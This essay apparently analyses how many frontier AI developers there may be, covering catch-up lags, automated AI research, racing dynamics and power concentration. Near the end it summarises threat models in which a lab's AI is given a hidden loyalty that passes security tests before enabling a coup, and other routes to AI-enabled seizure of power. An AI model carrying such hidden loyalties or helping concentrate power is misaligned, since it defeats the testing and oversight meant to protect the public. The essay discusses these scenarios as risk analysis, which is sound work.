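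The last column shows why copying old capabilities cheaply doesn't bring a follower to the frontier. If catch-up progress is threefold, the price of an old capability falls threefold each year while the rival's budget triples, so the rival can afford something nine times as expensive at the old prices. A rival with a tenth of the leader's budget needs a tenfold improvement to match what the leader has now, which takes a little over a year. By then the leader has built something better and is again about a year ahead. The lag in years is ln(1/*f*) / ln(*g* × *s*), where *f* is the rival's budget as a fraction of the leader's, *g* is the rate of catch-up progress and *s* is the yearly growth of both budgets. A higher *g* shortens the lag, but the lag disappears only if the rival's budget equals the leader's.

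This model is crude because it treats progress as smooth and assumes that both developers use their money equally well. DeepSeek's success suggests that a clever follower can do better than its budget would suggest, and Meta's record, discussed below, shows that a rich one may do worse. Still, the model's results are similar to the measured lags of about four months for open-weight models and seven for Chinese ones. Those lags could reflect either fast catch-up progress or rivals that spend more than a tenth as much as the leaders.

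Korinek and Vipra's best evidence of dispersion also fits the model. In September 2023 they wrote that GPT-4 had a significant lead over everything else on the market. By November 2024, 16 labs had surpassed the original GPT-4 on a popular ranking based on users' votes. The capability had spread quickly, but most of the 16 had only caught up with an old model. OpenAI's best model now scored 1,340, compared with 1,186 for the original GPT-4, which by the ranking's formula means that users would prefer it to the original about 71% of the time.

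### What followers can borrow

The most direct way to copy a capability without stealing anything is distillation, in which a developer sends a better model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. These answers are often more useful for training than ordinary internet text because they show how a capable model handles the tasks the developer cares about. The leader can make distillation harder by blocking suspicious accounts, hiding the model's intermediate reasoning or keeping its best model for its own staff. The last is the most reliable defence, but the leader then loses revenue that would pay for the next model. Distillation is less useful for surpassing the better model, since nobody can collect good answers from it to questions it gets wrong.

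A follower that uses published weights has to pay only for fine-tuning and running the model, not for pre-training. Meta gave away its Llama models partly because its main business is advertising. Korinek and Vipra think it also did so because the first Llama was clearly behind the frontier in February 2023, and giving it away was the only way to matter in the market. Developers that trail therefore have a motive to publish their weights, which helps newcomers as long as some developer trails closely and can afford to give its models away. A company that took the lead might lose this motive.

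Staff take knowledge with them when they leave. Former OpenAI employees started Anthropic in 2021, and two of OpenAI's former leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, have since started labs. Someone who knows which experiments failed can save a new employer much of the cost of repeating them. Most labs shared their methods freely before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 but have since become secretive, so this knowledge matters more than it used to. But it is of limited use without compute, and the leading labs can outbid a start-up for the same people.

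Theft could close a gap more suddenly. A trained model's weights are files, so anyone who copies them and has enough chips to run them gets the model's capability at once. But stolen weights, like published ones, go out of date. A thief with a lot of compute might gain more from stealing the lab's methods, which would also improve the thief's next model. Theft is therefore more likely to give the leaders one or two strong rivals, perhaps backed by a government, than to create dozens of frontier developers.

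Training a model across many small sites could help organisations that have chips but no giant data centre. Chips that train one model together must keep exchanging results, which is fast inside a building and slow between distant ones. New methods let each site work for longer between exchanges, but these organisations would still need to obtain enough chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest, so matching Colossus 2 would take about 14 such sites. The leading labs, which already use many sites, can also adopt the new methods.

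### Who has got in, and who has dropped out

The history of frontier AI is short, but it includes several serious attempts to enter.

| Developer | Start | Best result in the attempt to catch up | Time taken | Distance from the leader, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | Briefly first on the users' ranking, March 2024 | About 3 years | Leader |
| xAI | March 2023 | Third on the same ranking, with a model released in August 2024 | 17 months | About 5 months |
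| DeepSeek | 2023 | Close to the best in reasoning, early 2025 | About 18 months | About 6 months |
| Meta | February 2023 (first Llama) | In the top ten, November 2024 | Over 3 years without taking the lead | About 6 months |
| Mistral | 2023 | Has not reached the frontier | Over 3 years | About 17 months |

xAI is the best case for easy entry. To Korinek and Vipra, its rise showed how open the market was to anyone willing to spend enough. It had unusual advantages, including Elon Musk's money and the data of his social network X, and it did not stay near the top. Although it now rents Colossus 1 to Anthropic, it was planning in 2026 to expand its second site to the equivalent of about 1.4 million H100s, so it has hardly given up.

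Meta trails Anthropic despite having money, data and chips. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's AI lab used the equivalent of about 1 million H100s at the end of 2025, close to Anthropic's 1.2 million, though both figures are uncertain. Meta had also offered top researchers enormous pay packages. Eight months later, its best model was half a year behind Anthropic's. Fixed costs explain why most organisations can't compete, but they don't explain the gap between two companies that can both afford to.

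DeepSeek remains the strongest evidence that a good team can make up for a small budget. Mistral is still well behind the frontier despite backing from Microsoft, Nvidia and others. Its survival shows that a developer can stay in business without being at the frontier, so the number of AI companies can grow without adding to the number of leaders.

The latest wave of entrants is larger. Singh (2026), in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, cites a count by *The Economist* of 29 new research labs, founded over two years, that had raised $23 billion between them, or about $800 million each on average. Fewer than 35% had released a commercial product. At its recent rate, Anthropic spends $23 billion on compute and infrastructure in about seven months, so if all 29 labs tried to win by training bigger models, nearly all would fail. They have a better chance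 with a method that needs less compute, and many are pursuing long-term research of that kind. Murati's Thinking Machines Lab was about 11 months behind the frontier by September 2026, within two years of her leaving OpenAI.

Other start-ups have dropped out by selling their people and technology. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Inflection's co-founders and most of its staff in exchange for a $650 million licensing deal. Amazon did something similar with Adept, and Google with Character.AI for $2.7 billion, according to Mint's *Meta’s Manus purchase fits a pattern of global AI industry consolidation* (2026). Korinek and Vipra think the rising cost of staying in the race was an important reason for these deals. This way, a large company gets the researchers without formally buying a competitor, which would draw more antitrust scrutiny.

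The three developers that got to the front, or close to it, took between 17 months and three years. These times are probably too short for a founder starting now. They leave out everyone who tried and failed, and Anthropic's spending on compute has grown about 90-fold since 2023. Two years from late 2026 is thus barely enough for an unknown company to start, raise tens of billions of dollars and catch up. If a new leader appears in that time, it will probably be an organisation that already exists, such as one of the six developers a few months behind or a cloud company that already owns the chips. (Epoch AI admits that it knows little about Amazon's and Microsoft's own frontier projects.)

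Ten years is long enough for at least three such entries in a row, even if each takes three years. A two-year plan can reasonably be built around today's companies, provided it doesn't depend on which of them is ahead. A ten-year plan might still assume there will be few developers, since the cost of working at the frontier limits their number, but it shouldn't assume which companies they will be.

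### Would a financial crash spread the industry out?

All of this assumes that investors keep paying. In August, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concluded from Anthropic's expansion that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. By November, investors were more nervous. Krugman, in *After the Bubble Bursts*, noted that hyperscalers' shares had fallen 27% from their peak and that insurance against AI companies defaulting on their bonds had become much more expensive, though he did not claim to know whether this was the turning point. The boom depends on outside money. In testimony to the US Senate in June, West (2026) cited a Morgan Stanley forecast that the big technology companies would spend nearly $3 trillion through 2028 and generate only half of that in cash.

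A crash could help smaller developers. The United States has over 3,000 data centres planned or under construction, according to *After the AI Crash* (2026), and bankrupt owners might sell theirs cheaply. Researchers would be easier to hire. *The Indian Express* compares the leftover infrastructure to the fibre-optic cable from the dot-com boom, which later made internet access cheap. But the comparison is doubtful because AI chips have short lives, whereas railway tracks laid in the 1880s were still useful in the 1920s, as Kshirsagar (2025) points out in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*. A start-up that buys used chips after a crash has little time to use them before newer ones make them uncompetitive. Kshirsagar suggests that open-weight models might be more useful after a crash, since anyone could go on building on them.

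Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a railway-style bust could concentrate the industry by letting the dominant firms absorb their rivals, unless regulators act first. The American railway industry consolidated after the Panic of 1873, and by the early 1900s seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of the country's track. When credit dries up, companies that depend on it have to sell, and the only buyers are those with cash. Mint expects the same to happen to start-ups if confidence in AI falls.

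It is less clear that today's leading labs would do the buying. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute and have committed to paying for much more. Common Dreams' *Will the AI Bubble Burst in the Face of the Working Class?*, an opinion article, says that Anthropic disclosed $657 billion of infrastructure deals in its filing to go public, $498 billion of which it can't cancel. If that is right, the deals it can't cancel equal more than seven years of revenue at the July 2026 rate. Anthropic could manage that if its revenue kept growing quickly. If growth slowed, the commitments might force it to sell itself to Amazon, Apple or another large company, a possibility that Not Boring's *Of Miracles and Moats* raises. The number of frontier developers might hardly change, but the buyer's executives would make the decisions.

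The dot-com crash also had a mixed result, leaving the industry more concentrated but with several newcomers among the eventual winners. Onwurah (2026), who was a telecoms engineer at the time, recalls in *Dot-Com lessons for the AI bubble* that the crash wiped out most companies, while Microsoft, Google, Amazon and later Facebook bought would-be rivals and grew into giants. But Google was two years old when the crash began, and Facebook didn't exist yet. WorldCom and Global Crossing, which had built much of the infrastructure, went bankrupt.

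The cloud companies most likely to rescue the labs could be in trouble too. Sharma (2026), in *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays*, reports that Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to its earnings in the first quarter of 2026, and that Alphabet booked about $28.7 billion of similar paper gains. If the labs lost value, these gains would reverse just as the cloud companies lost some of their largest customers. Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, the cloud companies have profitable businesses outside AI, so they would probably still be able to buy the labs. But they might not want to keep spending at the same rate afterwards.

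Chinese developers would gain on the leaders if the crash cut American budgets more than Chinese ones, but that isn't a safe assumption either. Common Dreams, citing Reuters, reports that the STAR50 index of Chinese AI and chip companies had recently fallen 40% in under four months.

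## Could automated AI research let one lab pull far ahead?

In November 2026, Anthropic led OpenAI by about four months of ordinary progress. A rival that far behind has a nearly equivalent model. But if AI systems take over much of the research, the leader could make several years of progress, at today's pace, in four months. A rival still four months behind would then be several years behind by that measure.

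### How months turn into years

Suppose two labs follow the same path, one three months behind the other. The gap between their models is the progress the leader has made in the last three months. The frontier has been rising by 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, so at today's pace the gap is 3.5 points. If research goes four times as fast, the gap grows to a year's worth of today's progress, or 14 points. At ten times the pace, it is two and a half years' worth, or 35 points. By comparison, Mistral was 20 points behind Anthropic in September 2026.

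The follower also speeds up, but later. Suppose progress accelerates once a lab's AI can do most of its research, and the leader reaches that point in month 0 and the follower in month 3. Suppose also that the leader hits a limit in month 6 and returns to the old pace, and the follower hits the same limit in month 9. The table gives the gap in months of ordinary progress.

| Month | Event | Gap if research goes 4 times as fast | Gap if research goes 10 times as fast |
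|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Leader speeds up | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | | 6 | 12 |
| 2 | | 9 | 21 |
| 3 | Follower speeds up | 12 | 30 |
| 6 | Leader slows down | 12 | 30 |
| 7 | | 9 | 21 |
| 8 | | 6 | 12 |
| 9 | Follower slows down | 3 | 3 |

Real acceleration would be more gradual, but the gap would still equal the lag multiplied by the leader's average speed during that lag. The gap therefore grows only while the leader is accelerating, and it shrinks when progress slows. A leader that wanted a permanent advantage would have to use the gap while it lasted. If research went ten times as fast, a follower would have to cut its lag from three months to about nine days to stay as close as before.

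80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* illustrates two years of ordinary progress. In late 2023, Claude was a chatbot that couldn't look at a photo. By late 2025, Anthropic said it could work alone for more than 30 hours and build a workplace chat application. Someone with the 2025 model still couldn't have overpowered a government, even if everyone else had only the 2023 one. But the same gap could be decisive if it separated AI at about the level of human researchers from AI far beyond it.

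Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of frontier AI, worries that automated AI research could let one lab pull far ahead. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) observes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. She sees a good chance that a company with a lead of a few months when AI matches human researchers would soon have AI vastly more powerful than any competitor's. Other companies' systems would then be too weak to defend anyone against it, and the police and the army might have to rely on the leader's own AI for protection. As she says, the argument depends heavily on takeoff speed. It also assumes that the leader keeps its lead while progress accelerates, though leaks, chip shortages or governments could erode it.

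### What the labs have reported

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as their 2021–2025 average, but that AI could not yet design and develop its own successor unaided. In September the company published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a six-level scale from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where no human does. Claude "leads" at AL4, where it does most of a task under human supervision with only general instructions. Anthropic found no area of its research at AL5.

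Anthropic rated itself, using Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. The rating measures who does the work, so even a perfect one would not show how much faster the work goes. In *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that, under human direction, does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That claim has the same limitation. OpenAI aims to have a fully fledged AI researcher by March 2028.

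Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is crossed when capabilities improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In its public report in August, the company said AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It expressed less certainty in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also found a figure above two plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models of mid-July may already have crossed the threshold.

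That review was part of a wider assessment, for which METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Its findings, published in November, are the best evidence so far. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's own version of Epoch's index, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. It attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI, mostly AI that assists human researchers.

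The caveats are serious. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considers anything from 1.3 to 3 times possible after allowing for other uncertainties. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement, particularly on the 80%.

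A lab that doubled its speed should also have gained on its rivals. If Anthropic had progressed at twice the old pace for a year while OpenAI stayed at the old pace, Anthropic would have gained roughly 14 points on OpenAI. Its lead was under one point at the start of September and five points in November. One explanation is that Anthropic began from behind, since it only pulled ahead over the winter of 2025–26. OpenAI may also have accelerated, or Anthropic may have kept some of its gains in unreleased models. The public scores point more to faster progress across labs than to one lab pulling far ahead.

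Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's findings as a much bigger warning. Anthropic wrote in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" its threshold, but Cotra argues that it has already crossed it. She says a naive extrapolation of the trend implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, makes a similar extrapolation but allows that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit a bottleneck.

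### Can the acceleration sustain itself?

The extrapolation depends on the assumption that each improvement in AI makes the next one come faster. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, sets out a common way to model this. Suppose AI can do research as well as people and works on making itself more efficient. If its efficiency *A* doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But researchers working at the same time duplicate some of one another's work, so doubling their number multiplies output by only 2^λ, where λ is at most 1. Ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, to a degree measured by β. With a fixed number of chips, the growth rate of efficiency is then proportional to *A*^(λ − β).

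Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β and slows down if it is smaller. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4 (values chosen only for illustration), each doubling of efficiency makes growth 15% faster. With the values swapped, each doubling makes it 13% slower. In the first case, the equation implies infinite efficiency by a particular date, which hardly anyone expects. Forethought's analysis adds that such growth requires the time to build each new generation of AI to shrink towards zero. The fastest phase would probably end when developers could no longer shorten that time. A minimum build time also limits how many generations behind a rival can fall. If a generation takes at least a month, a rival three months behind is at most three generations behind, though each generation could be a big improvement.

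Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to estimate whether the loop is already strong enough. They multiply three quantities, and the acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than 1:

1. *The return to research.* Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year while research effort has also tripled, which gives a value of 1.
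2. *How much research effort rises with capability.* This is the unknown.
3. *How much capability rises with efficiency.* Epoch's data imply a value of about 6.5.

The second quantity must therefore exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on Epoch's index has to make research about 15% more productive. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI sped up engineers at all. Its staff later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a fourfold gain works out to about 9% per point (4^(1/16) = 1.09), well short of the required 15%.

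The fourfold figure is probably too high. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offered a low-confidence guess of 1.55, which would lower the gain to about 3% per point. But the threshold could also be too high. In one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7%, below their 9% figure. They also averaged over more than a year in which AI was becoming more useful to researchers, and they wrote before METR's November findings. In a note for METR (2026), two of the nine economists called the calibration very loose and said they could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

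The two results are compatible. AI can double the speed of progress without being able to keep raising it. A three-month lead would then grow to six months of ordinary progress and stay there.

### How much faster could it go?

Cotra estimates that researchers would have to become about ten times as productive to double the speed of AI progress. Capabilities depend on both training compute and algorithms, so if compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If labour and chips matter equally, research output rises only with the square root of labour, so labour must increase by the square of 2.5 to 3, or about 6 to 9 times. Faster research also uses up easy ideas sooner, which raises her estimate to about tenfold.

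Her first two steps also give a rough idea of what the faster cases in the earlier example would take.

| Overall speed of progress | Speed of algorithmic progress | Researchers' productivity |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.5 to 3 times | 6 to 9 times |
| 4 times | 5.5 to 7 times | 30 to 50 times |
| 10 times | 14.5 to 19 times | 210 to 360 times |

Anthropic's staff now estimate that they are about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Cotra notes that this fits her tenfold estimate, but METR treated the figure as very weak evidence because it came from informal Slack polls. Even if the figure is accurate, it is far below 210 times. A tenfold speed-up would probably require AI that does almost all of the research itself, or ways to learn more from each experiment.

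If the supply of chips for experiments became the main constraint, a lab with better AI researchers but fewer chips might lose its lead. Anthropic used less compute than OpenAI at the end of 2025, and Google owned several times as much as either of them used. Cunningham and colleagues add that some better algorithms help only in larger training runs, so a leader with excellent ideas could still have to wait for more compute to use them.

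Diminishing returns could end a burst of progress early. If a lab's software already gets 50% of its chips' potential performance, further work can at most double that. AI may also speed up the research that is easiest to check and leave the rest to people, whose speed would then limit overall progress. A lead gained this way would grow and then shrink, as in the first table. It might also be narrow. A lab could be years ahead in programming and mathematics but only months ahead in messier work such as running a business, so its lead would give it less power than its benchmark scores suggested.

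METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck at Anthropic in the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this conclusion because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

### Leaks and governments

Imitation keeps followers close at today's pace, and it would help them even more if research accelerated. At ten times the pace, a leaked method that saves a rival one month saves it ten months of ordinary progress. Anthropic seems to take this risk seriously. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by arguing that details of the speed-up could give others a roadmap for going faster. If he is right, part of the leader's advantage is know-how that a few departing employees could take with them. Rivals can also buy some of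 the speed-up if the leader sells its best model. Google's engineers, for example, already want to use Claude Code.

A government could also step in before one lab's lead became decisive. One reader replied to Cotra's June article that partial or full nationalisation was much more likely than a company overpowering a state. The lead would then belong to the government. Local opposition can also slow the leading lab. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data-centre projects cancelled because of such opposition in the first three months of 2026.

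Governments would have to act quickly, because in the tenfold example the gap grows from three months to thirty within a quarter. Officials who watched only the models on sale might not notice until later.

### Leads that outsiders can't see

Public rankings cover models that people outside the lab can test. By October 2026, Anthropic had three internal models that were better than any available to the public, according to 80,000 Hours. Anthropic had finished training them between July and October. When METR included unreleased models, it estimated the speed-up at 1.9, compared with the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with an earlier model, Haiku 5.5.

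If the leader holds its models back for longer than its rival does, the public ranking can be reversed. Suppose the leader is three months ahead but releases each model five months after finishing it, while the follower waits one month. The follower's newest public model then matches what the leader had four months ago, but the leader's newest public model is what it had five months ago, so the follower looks a month ahead to outsiders.

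Acceleration can hide the size of a lead even if both labs wait equally long to release their models. In the first table, at four times the usual pace, the real gap in month 3 is a year of ordinary progress. If both labs release each model three months after building it, the public in month 3 will be comparing models from before the speed-up and will see a gap of only three months.

A leading lab has good reasons to keep its best model for internal use. Doing so prevents distillation, stops rivals from using the model for their own research, and frees chips for experiments. But the lab can afford to do this for long only if its investors are patient or the research is worth more than the lost sales. Cotra would prevent this by requiring companies to sell any model they use internally.

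*When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, warns that outsiders learn about automated AI research almost entirely from patchy, voluntary disclosures by companies, so extreme scenarios may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies and others track additional indicators, such as the share of a lab's research spending that goes on capital rather than staff. A sharp rise in that share could reveal, before any new model went on sale, that AI was taking over the research.

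## Is the world safer with few developers or with many?

People who want few developers of advanced AI worry that rivals will rush and that any one of them could make a disastrous mistake, while people who want many worry that nobody could stop a lone winner from abusing its power. Neither side has much direct evidence, so both argue from simple models, history and personal guesses. These sources suggest that the number of developers matters less than how close the top two are and whether anyone outside can check what they build.

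### Why rivals cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams trade safety for speed. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is also its chance of success, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.3 has a 30% chance of succeeding and a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

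A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. How it values a rival's success depends on the enmity between teams, which runs from 0 to 1. At zero enmity, a team values a rival's success as much as its own, while at full enmity it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, the leader's capability is 0.9, the runner-up's is 0.7, and enmity is full. If the leader chooses a safety of 0.5, its score is 0.4. The runner-up can beat that by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3. It takes the risk because this gives it almost a 30% chance of success, and it gains nothing if the leader wins. The leader can prevent this only by cutting its safety to 0.2, which raises its score to 0.7. The runner-up would then have to drop all precautions to draw level, and would be certain to cause a disaster if it won. The leader therefore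 ends up with a safety of 0.2, which equals its lead in capability.

More generally, call the leader's safety *s*, its lead Δ and the enmity *e*. The runner-up can win with a safety just below *s* − Δ, which is also its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). It therefore stays out as long as *s* − Δ is no more than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader chooses the highest safety that keeps the runner-up out, which is Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1.

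The number of teams matters because the top two tend to be closer in capability when there are more teams. If *n* capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1, they divide that range into *n* + 1 intervals with the same average length. The gap between the top two is one of these intervals, so it averages 1/(*n* + 1). At full enmity, average safety is therefore one third with two teams and one sixth with five. The general formula of Armstrong and colleagues agrees, giving a 67% chance of disaster with two teams and 83% with five.

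The table shows average safety under different assumptions. In the last column, capabilities range from 0 to 5 instead of 0 to 1, so a team gains relatively little by skimping on safety.

| Teams | Full enmity | Half enmity | Full enmity, wider range of capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 81% |
| 5 | 17% | 33% | 61% |
| 10 | 9% | 18% | 42% |

Halving the enmity among five teams improves safety about as much as reducing their number to two. A lone team would take full precautions because it has no competitors. At full enmity with the narrower range of capabilities, adding a second team therefore creates most of the danger, and merging ten labs into five would raise average safety only from 9% to 17%. With the wider range, teams after the second matter more, and the same merger would raise average safety from 42% to 61%.

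In the formula, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second-place team, not on the number of teams, so removing the third-place team has no effect. Removing the second-place team could change the leader's safety a lot. If OpenAI is Anthropic's only close rival, merging all the developers behind them would not give Anthropic more time to be careful, and would give Anthropic less time if the merged company became a serious contender.

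The figures depend on the strong assumptions that the first powerful AI decides everything, that precautions only slow a team down, and that all teams immediately reach a Nash equilibrium, where none can gain by changing only its own choice. The model also assumes that each team knows exactly how much risk it is taking. Real labs don't, and an optimistic one might take risks that it would refuse if it understood them. But the model also leaves out customers, courts and regulators, and it ignores precautions that also improve the product, such as making an AI follow instructions reliably.

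Safety also depends on what the teams know about one another's capabilities. If no team knows even its own capability, average safety at full enmity is one half with two teams and one fifth with five, slightly better than when every team knows all the teams' capabilities. If each team knows only its own capability, more teams can reduce the danger. With half enmity and the wider range of capabilities, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one. Today's labs are closer to full information because anyone can compare their public models, though this comparison leaves out unreleased models.

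Some insiders recognise this pressure at their own companies. *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?* (Sharma and Monalisa) discusses the resignation of Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic. He said neither company was acting responsibly, and researchers still at Anthropic publicly agreed with parts of his warning. By his account, a company can see the danger of moving too fast and still not slow down because a competitor won't. This is good evidence that labs feel the pressure, but it doesn't show how much safety they give up because of it.

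### When one mistake is enough

Competition is one reason to worry about having many developers. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe another, which would remain even if every developer cared only about the common good. If any one of several people can take a risky step, the person who most overestimates its benefits will be the one to take it. They compare this to an auction, where the winner may well have paid too much because, as Armstrong (2016) points out in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, everyone else thought the item was worth less.

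Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each had chosen to keep it secret. Then the staff of the magazine *The Progressive* worked out the mechanism and published it. They believed that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War and that ending it justified helping other countries build the bomb. Whether or not they were right, the four governments' restraint could not keep the mechanism secret once a fifth party that knew it decided to publish.

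Suppose a step would be harmful, and each developer has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking it beneficial. If they judge independently, the chance that all *N* get it right is 0.95^*N*, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.95^*N*.

| Developers | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one goes ahead | 5% | 10% | 23% | 34% | 92% |

The 5% is only an illustration, and it would be higher for a step whose harm is less obvious. In one example from Bostrom and colleagues, the harm is only as large as the typical error in judging it. Each developer then has a 16% chance of making a mistake, and with four developers the chance that at least one does is about 50%.

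If fifty developers each had an independent 5% chance of making a mistake, the chance that at least one would make it would be 92%. That is probably too high for real labs, because they read the same research and hire from the same small pool of people. If the fifty took their views from five independent advisers, the chance would be 23%, the same as for five independent developers. If they all relied on the same evidence and always made the same mistakes, it would stay at 5% however many there were. But when labs that share their judgement do make a mistake, they may all make it at once, leaving nobody to warn of it.

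This argument applies mainly to steps that one developer can take alone and nobody can undo, such as publishing the weights of a dangerous model. It is weaker for an ordinary product launch, because the company can withdraw the product if something goes wrong, though it may already have done some harm.

It is also an argument against deciding separately rather than against having many developers. If five developers with independent 5% error rates all accepted a majority vote, three would have to be wrong at once, which has a chance of about 0.1%. That is some forty times safer than leaving the decision to one developer. Unanimity would not work as well. If a useful safety agreement needed everybody's signature, and each of the five had a 5% chance of wrongly refusing, it would fail 23% of the time. (Whether labs would really abide by such a vote is a separate question.)

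A developer that can't consult the others can still require a larger estimated benefit before it acts. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that when two developers could act, each should do so only if its estimate of the benefit is greater than about half the typical error in such estimates. With four developers, the estimate should be at least as large as the typical error. A lone developer needs no margin. But to use these calculations, each developer must know how many others could act and how large everyone's errors tend to be, which few real labs could say.

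A serious objection comes from history. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasizes Bostrom and colleagues' concession that past experience doesn't clearly support more conformity. Dissidents and mavericks achieved a lot of progress that most of their contemporaries opposed. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They also suggest that past societies may have been too deferential for other reasons, so a bias towards acting alone brought them closer to the right balance.

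Their second reply is the stronger one for AI. Whoever acts first already gains money and prestige, so there seems to be little excess caution for a few bold labs to correct. Ellsberg's case is still a good reason to protect employees who speak out, but he revealed how an institution had used its power, which is very different from giving everyone a dangerous tool.

### What a lone winner could do

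A single developer would have no rivals to race, and no other developer could make a dangerous mistake. But there might also be nobody able to restrain it. Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI, argues in *These Parchment Barriers* that rulers have always needed the cooperation of soldiers to use force, officials to run the bureaucracy, and taxpayers to fund both. If machines did most of this work, a ruler would no longer need to bargain with the public.

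*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how a small group that controls advanced AI could seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems loyal to one person. The chief executive of a lab could direct its AI workers to give the next generation of models a hidden loyalty, so that military robots pass every security test and later carry out a coup. Or a few officials could keep the best AI for hacking, weapons design and strategy to themselves, and use it to gain power until nobody could resist them. Strikes and civil disobedience would do little if AI could do the strikers' jobs. The new rulers could then replace even their own supporters, which would make their rule unusually hard to end.

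Having more developers helps most against the danger of one group having exclusive access to advanced AI, since a rival with nearly equal AI could spot a plot or defend against it. It helps much less if a president orders every supplier to make its military AI obey presidential commands, because five competing labs could all sell to the same army and leave its commander just as powerful as one lab would.

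In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, published by Forethought in November 2026, a writer who posts as nonplus estimates a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that developers have solved the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what their controllers intend. Most of the 23% involves a head of government. The two most likely routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI, and an elected leader joining forces with a leading AI company. Routes through the leader of an AI company account for only about 8%, mainly because the company's own government could see it becoming too powerful and stop it.

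The numbers are less precise than they look. The author gives wide ranges and explains that the estimates combine gut feeling with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut feelings. The ranking of the dangers is more useful. A strategy focused only on keeping chief executives in check would miss most of the risk.

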